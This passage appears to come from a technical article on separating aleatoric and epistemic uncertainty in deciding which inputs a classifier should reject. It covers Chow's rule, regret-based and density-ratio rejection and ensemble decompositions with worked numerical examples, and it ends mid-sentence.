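# Separating Aleatoric from Epistemic Uncertainty to Decide Which Inputs a Classifier Should Reject

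## Ambiguous inputs, novel inputs and the two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers return an answer for every input, however strange. A *rejection rule* determines whether to use the model's prediction for each input or withhold it, for instance so that a person can look instead. The share of inputs on which the model still predicts is its *coverage*. The rule requires a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. Many methods divide this uncertainty into an *aleatoric* part, which comes from chance, and an *epistemic* part, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The practical question is whether a rejection rule that uses both parts works better than one that uses a single score.

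Suppose a neural network trained to read handwritten digits from 0 to 9 receives two images, a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 and a photograph of a shoe. Nobody should rely on its prediction for either. The smudged digit is an *ambiguous input*, an input of a familiar kind for which more than one label is plausible. The shoe is a *novel input*, one from outside the distribution of the training data (also called "out-of-distribution"), and none of the ten labels is right for it. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) created both cases on a large scale. They added ambiguous digits to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, to make Dirty-MNIST, and used the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST as novel inputs.

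The network's last layer computes a score $z_i$ for each digit, and the *softmax* function turns the ten scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and sum to one. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread. It is zero when one class has all the probability, one bit when two classes share it equally, and about 3.3 bits when ten classes do. The simplest rejection rule withholds every prediction whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

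For the smudged digit, a good network assigns a probability of about 0.5 to 4 and 0.5 to 9, so the entropy is about one bit. For the shoe, the network must also divide the probability among the ten digits, because there is no eleventh class for "not a digit", and nothing in the training data constrains how. If the network happens to split it evenly between 2 and 7, the entropy is again one bit, and a rule based only on entropy can't distinguish the two images. If the network happens to assign 0.99 to 7 and 0.01 to 2, the entropy is about 0.08 bits and the rule accepts the shoe as a 7.

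In the Dirty-MNIST experiment, softmax entropy separated clean digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for images of clothing were arbitrary and overlapped with those for the digits. Mukhoti and colleagues add that different networks trained on the same data can give the same novel image low, medium or high entropy.

### Why one probability vector is not enough

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if we knew the true label probabilities. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing those probabilities, and more data could reduce it. *Total uncertainty* is the uncertainty of the model's final prediction, which the methods try to split into the other two. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa"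 means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the word as of the coin, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

A single probability cannot carry this difference, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\alpha$ be a coin's probability of landing heads, and let $Q$ describe what an observer knows about $\alpha$. The observer's prediction is the average

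$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \alpha \, dQ(\alpha)$$

If the observer knows that the coin is fair, $Q$ puts all its weight on $\alpha = 1/2$ and the prediction is 1/2. If the observer knows nothing and treats every $\alpha$ as equally likely, the prediction is also 1/2. Senge, Bösner and colleagues use this example in *Reliable Classification* to argue that ordinary Bayesian prediction "averages out" epistemic uncertainty, because integrating over $Q$ removes the information that distinguishes the two cases.

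$Q$ is a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over possible label probabilities. A common way to approximate it is to train an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task separately, and then average and compare their predictions. Suppose an ensemble has four members. On the smudged digit, all four assign probability 0.5 to 4 and 0.5 to 9. On the shoe, two members assign probability 1 to 2 and the other two assign probability 1 to 7. Both averages are an even split between two classes, with one bit of entropy, but the individual predictions are identical for the digit and conflict for the shoe. A method that keeps all four predictions can therefore classify the digit's uncertainty as aleatoric and the shoe's as epistemic.

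Aleatoric uncertainty has no real meaning for a shoe shown to a digit classifier. The label probabilities at an input $x$ are $p(y \mid x) = p(x,y)/p(x)$, and as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, if shoes never occur in the digit data, then $p(x) = 0$ and the fraction is undefined. Software will still return an aleatoric estimate for the shoe, but a low value is not evidence that the prediction is reliable.

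Whether uncertainty is "reducible" also depends on what one holds fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the data has one feature but separate cleanly when someone adds a second. If the digit reader also recorded the order of the pen strokes, many smudged 4s would no longer be ambiguous. An input is therefore ambiguous relative to a given set of features, and collecting more images of the same sort would not resolve the ambiguity.

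### Where the distinction comes from

Engineers who assess rare disasters used the two terms long before machine learning adopted them. *Aleatory*, as they usually write it, refers to chance, and *epistemic* to knowledge. An early example is the 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for nuclear waste. According to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the analysts separated uncertainty about which disruptions might strike the site over 10,000 years (aleatory) from uncertainty about model inputs that they could not determine precisely (epistemic).

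In *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), a US National Research Council panel on earthquake hazards doubted that separating the two kinds of uncertainty should change decisions. It argued that a rational person should bet the same way before a coin flip, when the uncertainty is aleatory, as after it with the coin still covered, when the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic. The panel made an exception for cases where new information may arrive later and force an expensive change of plan. It also pointed out that an analyst can describe the same site with earthquakes that strike at random or with an uncertain number of hidden faults. The total uncertainty is about the same, but the epistemic share is much greater in the model with faults. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, use a pragmatic definition in which uncertainty is epistemic if the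 modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. Engineers still use the distinction, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) show in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*.

In 2014, Senge and colleagues argued for distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in machine learning, and tested their method for two-class problems on data from patients with chest pain. Their motive was similar to the motive for rejecting inputs, since a doctor who knows that the uncertainty comes from ignorance of a disease can consult the literature or ask a colleague before deciding.

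The idea became popular in deep learning after Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied it to networks that label every pixel of an image or estimate its depth. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty increases on data unlike the training set, whereas aleatoric uncertainty does not. This claim makes the split look useful for rejection, but their results support only part of it. When they moved a depth network from the outdoor scenes it had learned from to indoor scenes, its average epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87 while the aleatoric variance stayed about level (0.485 and 0.461). When they moved a labelling network from road scenes to indoor scenes, the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but the aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Kendall and Gal also found that models with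 only one of the two estimates ranked the pixels in much the same way, whichever estimate they used.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) list the claim about unfamiliar data among several misleading claims in this literature. More broadly, they object that researchers now use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many distinct quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, may mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, or the average entropy of a model's individual predictions, which are not equal in general.

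### Two older reject options

Researchers in pattern recognition had already built rules for both kinds of input, mostly without the words aleatoric and epistemic. C. K. Chow's rule, from the 1950s, withholds a prediction when the most probable class is not probable enough. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit Dubuisson and Masson (1993) with first adding a test for inputs far from every known class. Dubuisson and Masson called the new option *distance rejection*, as opposed to Chow's *ambiguity rejection*. For classes $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_M$, the two tests are:

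- ambiguity: withhold if $\max_i P(\omega_i \mid x) \le 1 - C_r$
- distance: withhold if $f(x) = \sum_i f(x \mid \omega_i)\,P(\omega_i) < C_D$

Here $P(\omega_i \mid x)$ is the probability of class $\omega_i$ given the input $x$, $f(x)$ is the density of the training data around $x$, and $C_r$ and $C_D$ are thresholds that the designer sets.

The ambiguity test cannot replace the distance test, because calculating the class probabilities involves dividing by the density $f(x)$, which removes the information about how rare the input is. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves of width 1, centred at 0 and 4. At $x = 2$, halfway between them, each class has probability 0.5, so the ambiguity test rejects the input. At $x = 20$, far from both, the class centred at 4 has probability 1 to about thirty decimal places because it is much closer. The ambiguity test accepts this input,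 and only the density, which is practically zero, shows that it is rare.

Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, used both tests in a system for spotting worn-out converters. They had measurements from one fresh converter and one aged one, and none from the stages in between, since ageing more converters on an engine bench would have cost too much. With $C_r = 0.3$, the system named a class only if its probability exceeded 0.7. With $C_D = 0.02$, it set aside measurements that resembled neither reference converter. (They also marked out regions of such unknown measurements that probably meant "still good" or "even worse".)

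*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs whose label is ambiguous, from novelty rejection, for inputs in regions with little or no training data. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain that ambiguity rejection requires the relation between inputs and labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, while novelty rejection requires the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$. A standard neural network classifier learns $P(Y \mid X)$ but not $P(X)$, which helps explain why its softmax output is unreliable on a novel input such as a shoe.

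Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection don't correspond exactly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity the case where the model is of the wrong type, such as one that draws a straight boundary between classes separated by a curve. More data of the same kind won't fix that error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify it as epistemic uncertainty because it comes from not knowing the right model. The affected inputs are neither unclear in themselves nor unlike the training data, so a rule designed to catch those two kinds of input may miss them.

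### Measuring a rejection score

Experiments on this subject often use three measures. One is the *AUROC*, the probability that a score ranks a random input that should be rejected above a random input that should be accepted. Suppose two shoes, which should be rejected, have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean digits, which should be accepted, have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The shoe has the higher score in five of the six possible shoe-digit pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random score gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

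An uncertainty score can have a misleadingly high AUROC if the test leaves out the hard cases. Mukhoti and colleagues report that the softmax entropy of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944. They warn that standard datasets of this sort contain little ambiguity, so confusing ambiguous inputs with novel ones does not lower a score's AUROC.

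The *risk-coverage curve* is the main tool for *selective prediction*, which means predicting only on the inputs with the lowest uncertainty scores. The curve shows the error rate on the accepted inputs at each level of coverage. Suppose a model classifies ten inputs, ranked from least to most uncertain, and gets the sixth, ninth and tenth wrong. Its error rate is 30% at full coverage. At 80% coverage, which excludes the last two inputs, the error rate is one in eight, or 12.5%, and at 50% it is zero. Some authors plot accuracy against the share of rejected inputs instead, which conveys the same information. Hendrickx and colleagues note that accuracy and coverage compete, since a model can look very accurate if it rejects almost every input.

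*Rank correlation* compares how two scores order the same inputs, without using labels. It runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If one score orders four inputs A, B, C, D and another orders them B, A, C, D, the usual version (Spearman's) gives 0.8.

### What the split would have to deliver

The hope is that the aleatoric estimate is high on ambiguous inputs and the epistemic estimate is high on novel ones, so that a rule using both lets through fewer failures than a rule using one. This requires the two estimates to differ in practice. If their rank correlation were 1, rejecting an input when either score is too high would be the same as using a single threshold on one of them. Full separation, which researchers call *disentanglement*, means that each estimate responds only to its own kind of uncertainty.

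The joint rule also has to reduce failures *at equal coverage*. A rule that withholds the 50 inputs out of 1,000 with the highest aleatoric estimates and the 50 with the highest epistemic estimates may withhold as many as 100. Comparing it with a single-score rule that withholds 50 would be unfair, because the joint rule can produce fewer errors simply by having the classifier answer less often. For a fair comparison, the single-score rule should withhold the same number of inputs as the joint rule.

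Estimates that differ may still not succeed in that comparison. In a small demonstration with an ensemble of five networks, Mukhoti and colleagues found that total uncertainty was high both where the labels were ambiguous and where there was no training data, so one threshold on the total may catch both kinds of input. The example of the earthquake panel's bettor also suggests that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if the only choice is to answer or to withhold.

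Unlike a covered coin, which must show heads or tails, a shoe has no correct label among the ten digits. Suppose a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, and the shoe has 0.6 bits, all of it epistemic. A rule based on total uncertainty rejects the digit first, even though a guess between 4 and 9 would be right about half the time and any answer for the shoe would be wrong. A rule that gave more weight to epistemic uncertainty could reject the shoe first, provided that the epistemic estimate is high for shoes and low for smudged digits.

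## Choosing what to reject and finding the ideal score

The score a rejection rule should use depends on the goal. With the same model, a hospital that wants few wrong diagnoses may reject different inputs than a developer who wants to find where the training data are too sparse. For each goal, we can work out the score that a designer with perfect knowledge would choose. This ideal score shows whether separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty could help even in principle.

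The calculation starts from a *loss*, a number for how bad a prediction turns out to be given the true label. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Three quantities then describe a model at an input $x$:

- The *risk* $T(x)$ is the expected loss of the model's prediction under the true label probabilities.
- The *Bayes risk* $A(x)$ is the expected loss of the best possible predictor, which knows those probabilities.
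- The *regret* $E(x) = T(x) - A(x)$ is the extra loss that comes from the model not being that predictor.

$T$, $A$ and $E$ stand for total, aleatoric and epistemic. Suppose a smudged digit is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4. A model that answers 9 is wrong with probability 0.6, while the best answer, 4, is wrong with probability 0.4, so $T = 0.6$, $A = 0.4$ and $E = 0.2$. A model that answers 4 has zero regret ($E = 0$) but is still wrong with probability 0.4.

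The regret depends on the loss. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image that is a cat with probability 0.9, for which a two-class model predicts 0.55. The 0/1 regret is zero because the model still picks the more likely class. The log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, yields a regret of 0.29. The *Brier loss*, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, yields 0.245.

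### Chow's rule

Suppose every error costs 1 and every withheld prediction costs $\varepsilon$. Accepting the prediction at $x$ then costs $T(x)$ on average and rejecting it costs $\varepsilon$, so the cheapest policy is to

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } T(x) > \varepsilon.$$

This is Chow's rule. If the model always picks the most probable class, then $T(x) = 1 - \max_i P(\omega_i \mid x)$, and the rule matches the ambiguity test from the older literature with $C_r = \varepsilon$.

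Designers often can't assign a loss to rejecting an input. They may instead want the highest coverage at a given error rate, or the lowest error rate at a given coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both goals lead to a threshold on the risk, as minimizing expected loss does when the rejection loss is known. Only the value of the threshold differs. If many inputs have a risk exactly at the threshold, the rule may have to accept a random share of them. To see why a threshold is best at a given coverage, suppose a rule accepts an input with risk 0.3 and rejects an equally common one with risk 0.2. Swapping them lowers the error rate without changing the coverage, so the best rule accepts the lowest-risk inputs. The result holds for any loss and any fixed classifier, however poor.

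So if the designer knows $T$ exactly and all errors are equally bad, splitting $T$ into $A$ and $E$ doesn't help decide what to reject. On the smudged digit, where the model wrongly prefers 9, $A = 0.4$ and $E = 0.2$. A messier digit might be a 4, 7 or 9 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the model answers 4, then $A = 0.6$ and $E = 0$. The model is wrong 60% of the time on both digits, so treating them differently could not reduce the number of errors. Benchmarks also score inputs by total uncertainty. For example, *probly* (2026), a software library for comparing uncertainty methods, uses it as the rejection score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

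"Total uncertainty" in such comparisons often means entropy, which is the wrong measure when a classifier is judged by how many errors it makes. Suppose a model is right about the label probabilities of two images. The first has two classes at 0.5 each, so its entropy is 1 bit and its risk of error is 0.5. The second has one class at 0.6 and four at 0.1, so its entropy is higher, at about 1.77 bits, but its risk is only 0.4. An entropy threshold rejects the second image first, although the model is more likely to classify it correctly. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue from theory and experiments that in selective prediction the uncertainty measure should match the loss used to judge the result. For 0/1 loss, that measure is one minus the highest averaged probability. A two-part rule may therefore beat entropy only because entropy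 was a poor choice of total.

### The epistemic reject option

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, changed the goal. Their rule pays the regret when it accepts a prediction and a fixed cost $\delta$ when it rejects one, and they proved that the best policy is to

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } E(x) > \delta.$$

The true label probabilities are unknown, so $E$ here is the expected regret, averaged over all parameter values that the training data leave plausible. The proof has two steps. First, the loss of the best possible predictor does not depend on the model's prediction, so the model should still predict whatever has the lowest ordinary expected loss. Second, with that prediction fixed, the penalty for each input is $E(x)$ if the rule accepts it and $\delta$ if the rule rejects it, so the rule selects the option with the smaller penalty.

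This result also gives a reason to use two familiar measures of epistemic uncertainty. Under log loss, the expected regret equals the *mutual information*, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For models that predict a number, the expected regret under squared loss equals the variance of the predicted mean across plausible parameter values.

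Although an error does harm whatever its source, ignoring $A$ makes sense if a rejected input goes to an expert who makes the best possible prediction from the same input and charges $\delta$ for it. The expected loss is then $A(x) + \delta$ for rejecting and $A(x) + E(x)$ for accepting. The Bayes risk $A(x)$ cancels, so rejecting is better when $E(x) > \delta$, which is the rule of Franc and Paplham. For example, a radiologist who sees the same blurred scan as the model can't remove the blur, so sending the scan on is worthwhile only if the model's prediction is worse than the radiologist's would be.

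Franc and Paplham illustrate the difference with a regression problem. The inputs follow a bell curve of width 1 around zero, and the labels scatter around the line $0.5x + 1$ with a noise variance of

$$v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04\,(x+8)^2.$$

The model is given this formula and the fact that the relation is a straight line, but it has to estimate the line's slope and height from ten training points. Under squared loss, $A(x)$ is the noise variance $v(x)$, $E(x)$ is the remaining variance in the model's estimate of the line at $x$, and $T(x)$ is their sum. One rule rejects inputs where $T(x) > 2$, and the other rejects inputs where $E(x) > 1$.

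The noise variance is 2.66 at $x = 0$, in the middle of the training data, and above 2 for every $x$ greater than about $-1.1$. About 87% of inputs from the training distribution lie in that range. The rule based on total uncertainty must reject all of them, even with a million training points. The epistemic rule accepts noisy inputs in the middle, where the ten training points determine the line fairly well. It rejects inputs far from those points, even near $x = -8$, where the labels have almost no noise but the model has to extrapolate.

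Because the two rules have different rejection costs, they have different coverage, so the example shows which regions each one rejects, not which rule is better. Franc and Paplham also compared rules across all levels of coverage in a simulation with cubic curves, averaged over 3,000 trials. The epistemic rule had the lowest regret at every size of training set, as expected of a rule that minimises regret. With few training points, ranking by total uncertainty did almost as well, since the epistemic part then made up most of the total. With more points, the total behaved increasingly like the aleatoric part alone.

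### Limits on both risk and regret

A designer may care about both quantities. Paplhám and colleagues look for the rule with the highest coverage whose accepted predictions have an average risk of at most $r$ and an average regret of at most $\gamma$. They proved that the best rule accepts an input when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1.

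To see where the weight comes from, treat the two limits as budgets. Accepting an input earns one unit of coverage and uses up some of each budget, at a price of $\nu_r$ per unit of risk and $\nu_\gamma$ per unit of regret. The input is worth accepting if

$$\nu_r\,T(x) + \nu_\gamma\,E(x) < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \nu_r\,A(x) + (\nu_r + \nu_\gamma)\,E(x) < 1.$$

Dividing by $2\nu_r + \nu_\gamma$ makes the two weights sum to one and gives

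$$\lambda = \frac{\nu_r + \nu_\gamma}{2\nu_r + \nu_\gamma}.$$

Regret counts toward both limits, because it is part of the risk and also has its own limit. Its weight is therefore never below that of the Bayes risk. If the regret limit is too loose to have any effect, $\nu_\gamma = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, which gives Chow's rule. If only the regret limit has an effect, $\nu_r = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, which gives the epistemic reject option. The designer chooses $r$ and $\gamma$, and these limits, together with the distribution of risk and regret over the inputs, determine $\lambda$ and $\tau$.

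The theorem assumes that the scores have no ties. Under 0/1 loss there are ties, because the regret is zero wherever the model picks the right class. The best rule may then again need to accept a random share of the inputs whose scores are at the threshold.

Consider three two-class inputs under Brier loss:

| Input | True probability of the likelier class | Model's probability for it | $A$ | $E$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.8$ |
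|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.724 | 0.624 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.210 | 0.096 |
| Misjudged | 0.974 | 0.500 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.250 | 0.370 |
| Mixed | 0.887 | 0.613 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.160 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the mixed input has the lowest score, and at $\lambda = 0.8$ the ambiguous one does. They change places where

$$0.40\,(1-\lambda) + 0.02\,\lambda = 0.20\,(1-\lambda) + 0.15\,\lambda,$$

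which gives $\lambda = 0.20/0.33 \approx 0.61$. The misjudged input has the highest score at every permitted $\lambda$.

If the rule has to reject one of the three inputs, it rejects the misjudged one whatever the weight, so the split makes no difference. If it may accept only one, the choice depends on whether the goal is low risk or low regret. The mixed input has a risk of 0.35 and a regret of 0.15, while the ambiguous one has a risk of 0.42 and a regret of 0.02. The model's own probabilities for these inputs are nearly the same (0.613 and 0.624), so a rule that used only them could not reliably choose between the two. The weight matters only when risk and regret rank the inputs differently, and on most of the datasets that Paplhám and colleagues tested, the two rankings are similar.

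### Novel inputs and the density ratio

Detecting novel inputs is a different goal with a different ideal score. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ the density of novel ones. The designer wants to flag as many novel inputs as possible while flagging, say, at most 5% of the familiar ones. The best score for this is the *density ratio*

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

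by a classical result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

For example, suppose images come in three kinds. Blank images make up 2% of the familiar inputs and 40% of the novel ones, dark images 3% and 30%, and ordinary images 95% and 30%. The ratios of novel share to familiar share are 20, 10 and about 0.3. Flagging the blank and dark images uses the whole 5% allowance for familiar inputs and catches 70% of the novel ones. No other choice within the allowance catches more. Ranking images by this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

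The old distance test rejects inputs where the density of the training data is low. It is the special case in which novel inputs are equally likely everywhere, so $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant and the ratio depends only on $p_{\text{in}}$. If novel inputs cluster somewhere, the distance test is no longer ideal, but designers seldom know in advance where they will cluster.

The density ratio does not depend on the labels or the loss, so it does not measure regret. In the earlier example, the two classes follow bell curves centred at 0 and 4. A model that has learned both curves correctly has practically no regret at $x = 20$, far from both centres, but the ratio there may be very large. More training data shrinks the epistemic uncertainty of a suitable model towards zero but does not change the ratio.

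Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they could calculate every ideal score exactly. The problem has one region where the curve oscillates quickly, one with little training data and one with heavy noise. They used each score to select the 20% of inputs it ranked worst. The risk score selected the noisy region, the regret score selected places where the model's curve was wrong, and the density ratio selected the region with little data. The risk and regret sets shared 26% of their combined inputs, and the risk and density ratio sets shared at most 1%.

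Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that if the designer penalises both errors on familiar inputs and the acceptance of novel ones, the ideal score is the risk plus a weighted density ratio. They also proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn this rule from familiar data alone.

### Reasons left for splitting

When only the number of errors matters, an exact total uncertainty is enough, so a two-part rule needs another justification. Unequal costs can provide one, but only if they are of a certain kind. If missing a disease costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the loss can include that difference, and Chow's rule still applies without splitting the uncertainty. For a patient with an 8% chance of the disease, answering "healthy" has a risk of 0.8 and answering "ill" has a risk of 0.92. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the rule withholds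 the prediction because both risks exceed $\varepsilon$, even though "healthy" is 92% likely to be correct.

The split matters when the cost of rejecting depends on why the model is uncertain. Return to the expert who takes over rejected inputs for a fee of $\delta$, and suppose that this expert can remove a fraction $f$ of the Bayes risk, for instance by ordering another test. Rejecting now costs $(1-f)A + \delta$ and accepting costs $A + E$, so the best policy is to reject when

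$$f A + E > \delta.$$

Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives $\lambda = 1/(1+f)$. If the expert can resolve all the ambiguity, $\lambda = 1/2$ and total uncertainty is the right score. If the expert can resolve none, $\lambda = 1$. In the table, the ambiguous and mixed inputs swap order at $f = 0.65$. A designer who can estimate how much ambiguity the expert resolves can use this formula to choose the weight.

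Another reason to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is that nobody knows the exact total uncertainty. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

 This remedy concerns the classes, but errors in the estimate can also follow the source of the uncertainty.

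Suppose the members of an ensemble are too alike, so their disagreement captures only a third of the true regret. The estimated totals for the table's inputs are then about 0.41 for the ambiguous input, 0.20 for the misjudged and 0.25 for the mixed. A rule based on this total accepts the misjudged input first, although its true risk is the highest of the three. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by three, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.75$, restores the correct order. This correction works so well only if the ensemble understates the regret by the same factor on every input. If the ensemble overstated the regret, the epistemic part would need less weight. An alternative to splitting the uncertainty is to estimate the total directly. Franc and colleagues, who proved that the three rejection goals share one rule, propose doing this by training a separate score on labelled examples to predict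 the classifier's loss.

Novel inputs with no correct label, such as the shoe, are an extreme case of badly estimated total uncertainty. The shoe's true risk is 1 because every digit label is wrong, so a rule with perfect knowledge would reject it. Its regret is zero because even the best predictor limited to ten digits would be wrong. A high epistemic estimate for the shoe would therefore be a useful sign that the input is unfamiliar, but it would not measure regret.

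The model's estimate of the risk can be far too low for such inputs. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of being a letter, a 9% chance of being a 4 and a 1% chance of being a 9. A classifier that has learned only digits, and learned them perfectly, gives 4 a probability of 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, although that answer is right only 9% of the time. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem and proves that for some label probabilities no fixed confidence threshold matches the best rule. In the paper's simplest example, all the known classes are equally likely, so the classifier's confidence is the same however probable the unknown class is.

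### Letting the decision define the uncertainty

If each goal has its own ideal score, one could drop the two kinds of uncertainty and start from the decision. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue for this in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They define the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as the expected loss of the best action under it:

$$h[p] = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\,[\ell(a, z)].$$

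Here $z$ is the unknown label and $a$ is the action. With squared loss, $h$ is the variance; with log loss, it is the entropy; and with 0/1 loss, it is one minus the highest probability. The loss therefore determines the measure. Adding "withhold" as an action with loss $\varepsilon$ gives Chow's rule, with the model's beliefs in place of the true probabilities. This derivation does not involve aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty as separate terms.

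Bickford Smith and colleagues still divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts. The reducible part is how much $h$ is expected to fall after unlimited new data, so it depends on the loss, how the model learns and which data someone collects. Mutual information is only an estimate of this quantity, and in their simple simulations the estimate was poor when the model had seen few examples.

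Other critics find contradictions in the definitions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the label depends entirely on a hidden binary fact. No amount of the usual data reveals this fact, but a single observation of another kind would. The uncertainty about the label is entirely epistemic when measured by mutual information. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot always be both the mutual information and the part that disappears with more training data.

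*Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a second-order distribution that allows only two possibilities, each assigning all probability to a different class. The ensemble that split between 2 and 7 on the shoe is an example. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by disagreement, but close to zero when measured by how many explanations remain possible, because only two are left.

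These objections matter less for building a rejection rule than for finding a universal definition. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model. The designer of a rejection rule fixes the model, the input features and the loss, and $A$ and $E$ then have exact meanings and add up to the risk. Hofman and colleagues also keep both parts but derive them from whichever loss suits the task.

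The decision-based account contains the same quantities under other names. Bickford Smith and colleagues compare a model with a reference distribution by taking the model's expected loss and subtracting the loss that remains for someone who knows that distribution. If the reference is the true label distribution, the difference is the regret $E = T - A$.

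## Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

The ideal scores depend on the true label probabilities, which nobody knows outside a simulation. An ensemble offers a substitute. If several networks fit the training data about equally well, any of them could be close to the truth, and the differences between their predictions suggest how far off the average might be. The standard procedure has five steps:

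1. Train $M$ networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples.
2. Run the input through all of them and average their probabilities to get $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}$.
3. Compute the entropy of this average, which is the total uncertainty.
4. Compute the entropy of each member's own prediction and average the results, which gives the aleatoric estimate.
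5. Subtract the aleatoric estimate from the total. The difference is the mutual information, which is the epistemic estimate.

In symbols,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws a label from its prediction. $I$ is how many bits of uncertainty about the label we would remove, on average, by learning which member was picked. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all members make the same prediction.

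With two members and two classes, if both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one predicts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the total is also 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because each member is certain. If they predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total is still 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.53 bits.

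### Getting the members from one network

Ensembles usually have only five to ten members because each member takes a full training run, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Two other methods take less compute because they need only one trained network.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units on every pass. It normally stops after training, but *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps it on and counts each pass of the same input as one member of the ensemble. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, used 30 passes with a dropout rate of one half, and got the same results with 10.

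The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. The distribution is narrower in directions where a small change to the weights would worsen the fit to the training data more. Each random draw from it gives the weights of a new ensemble member.

Steps 2 to 5 stay the same, but the results may differ because separately trained networks can arrive at quite different solutions, whereas the Laplace approximation covers only the neighbourhood of one. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons. The ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose, while almost only the epistemic estimate rose with the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation's total was about five times the ensemble's.

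### The split for other losses

Entropy corresponds to log loss, and Hofman and colleagues define the split for other losses in the same way. The total uncertainty is the loss we should expect from the averaged prediction if each member were equally likely to be right. The aleatoric part is the loss that would remain if we knew which member was right, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two.

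For Brier loss, this gives

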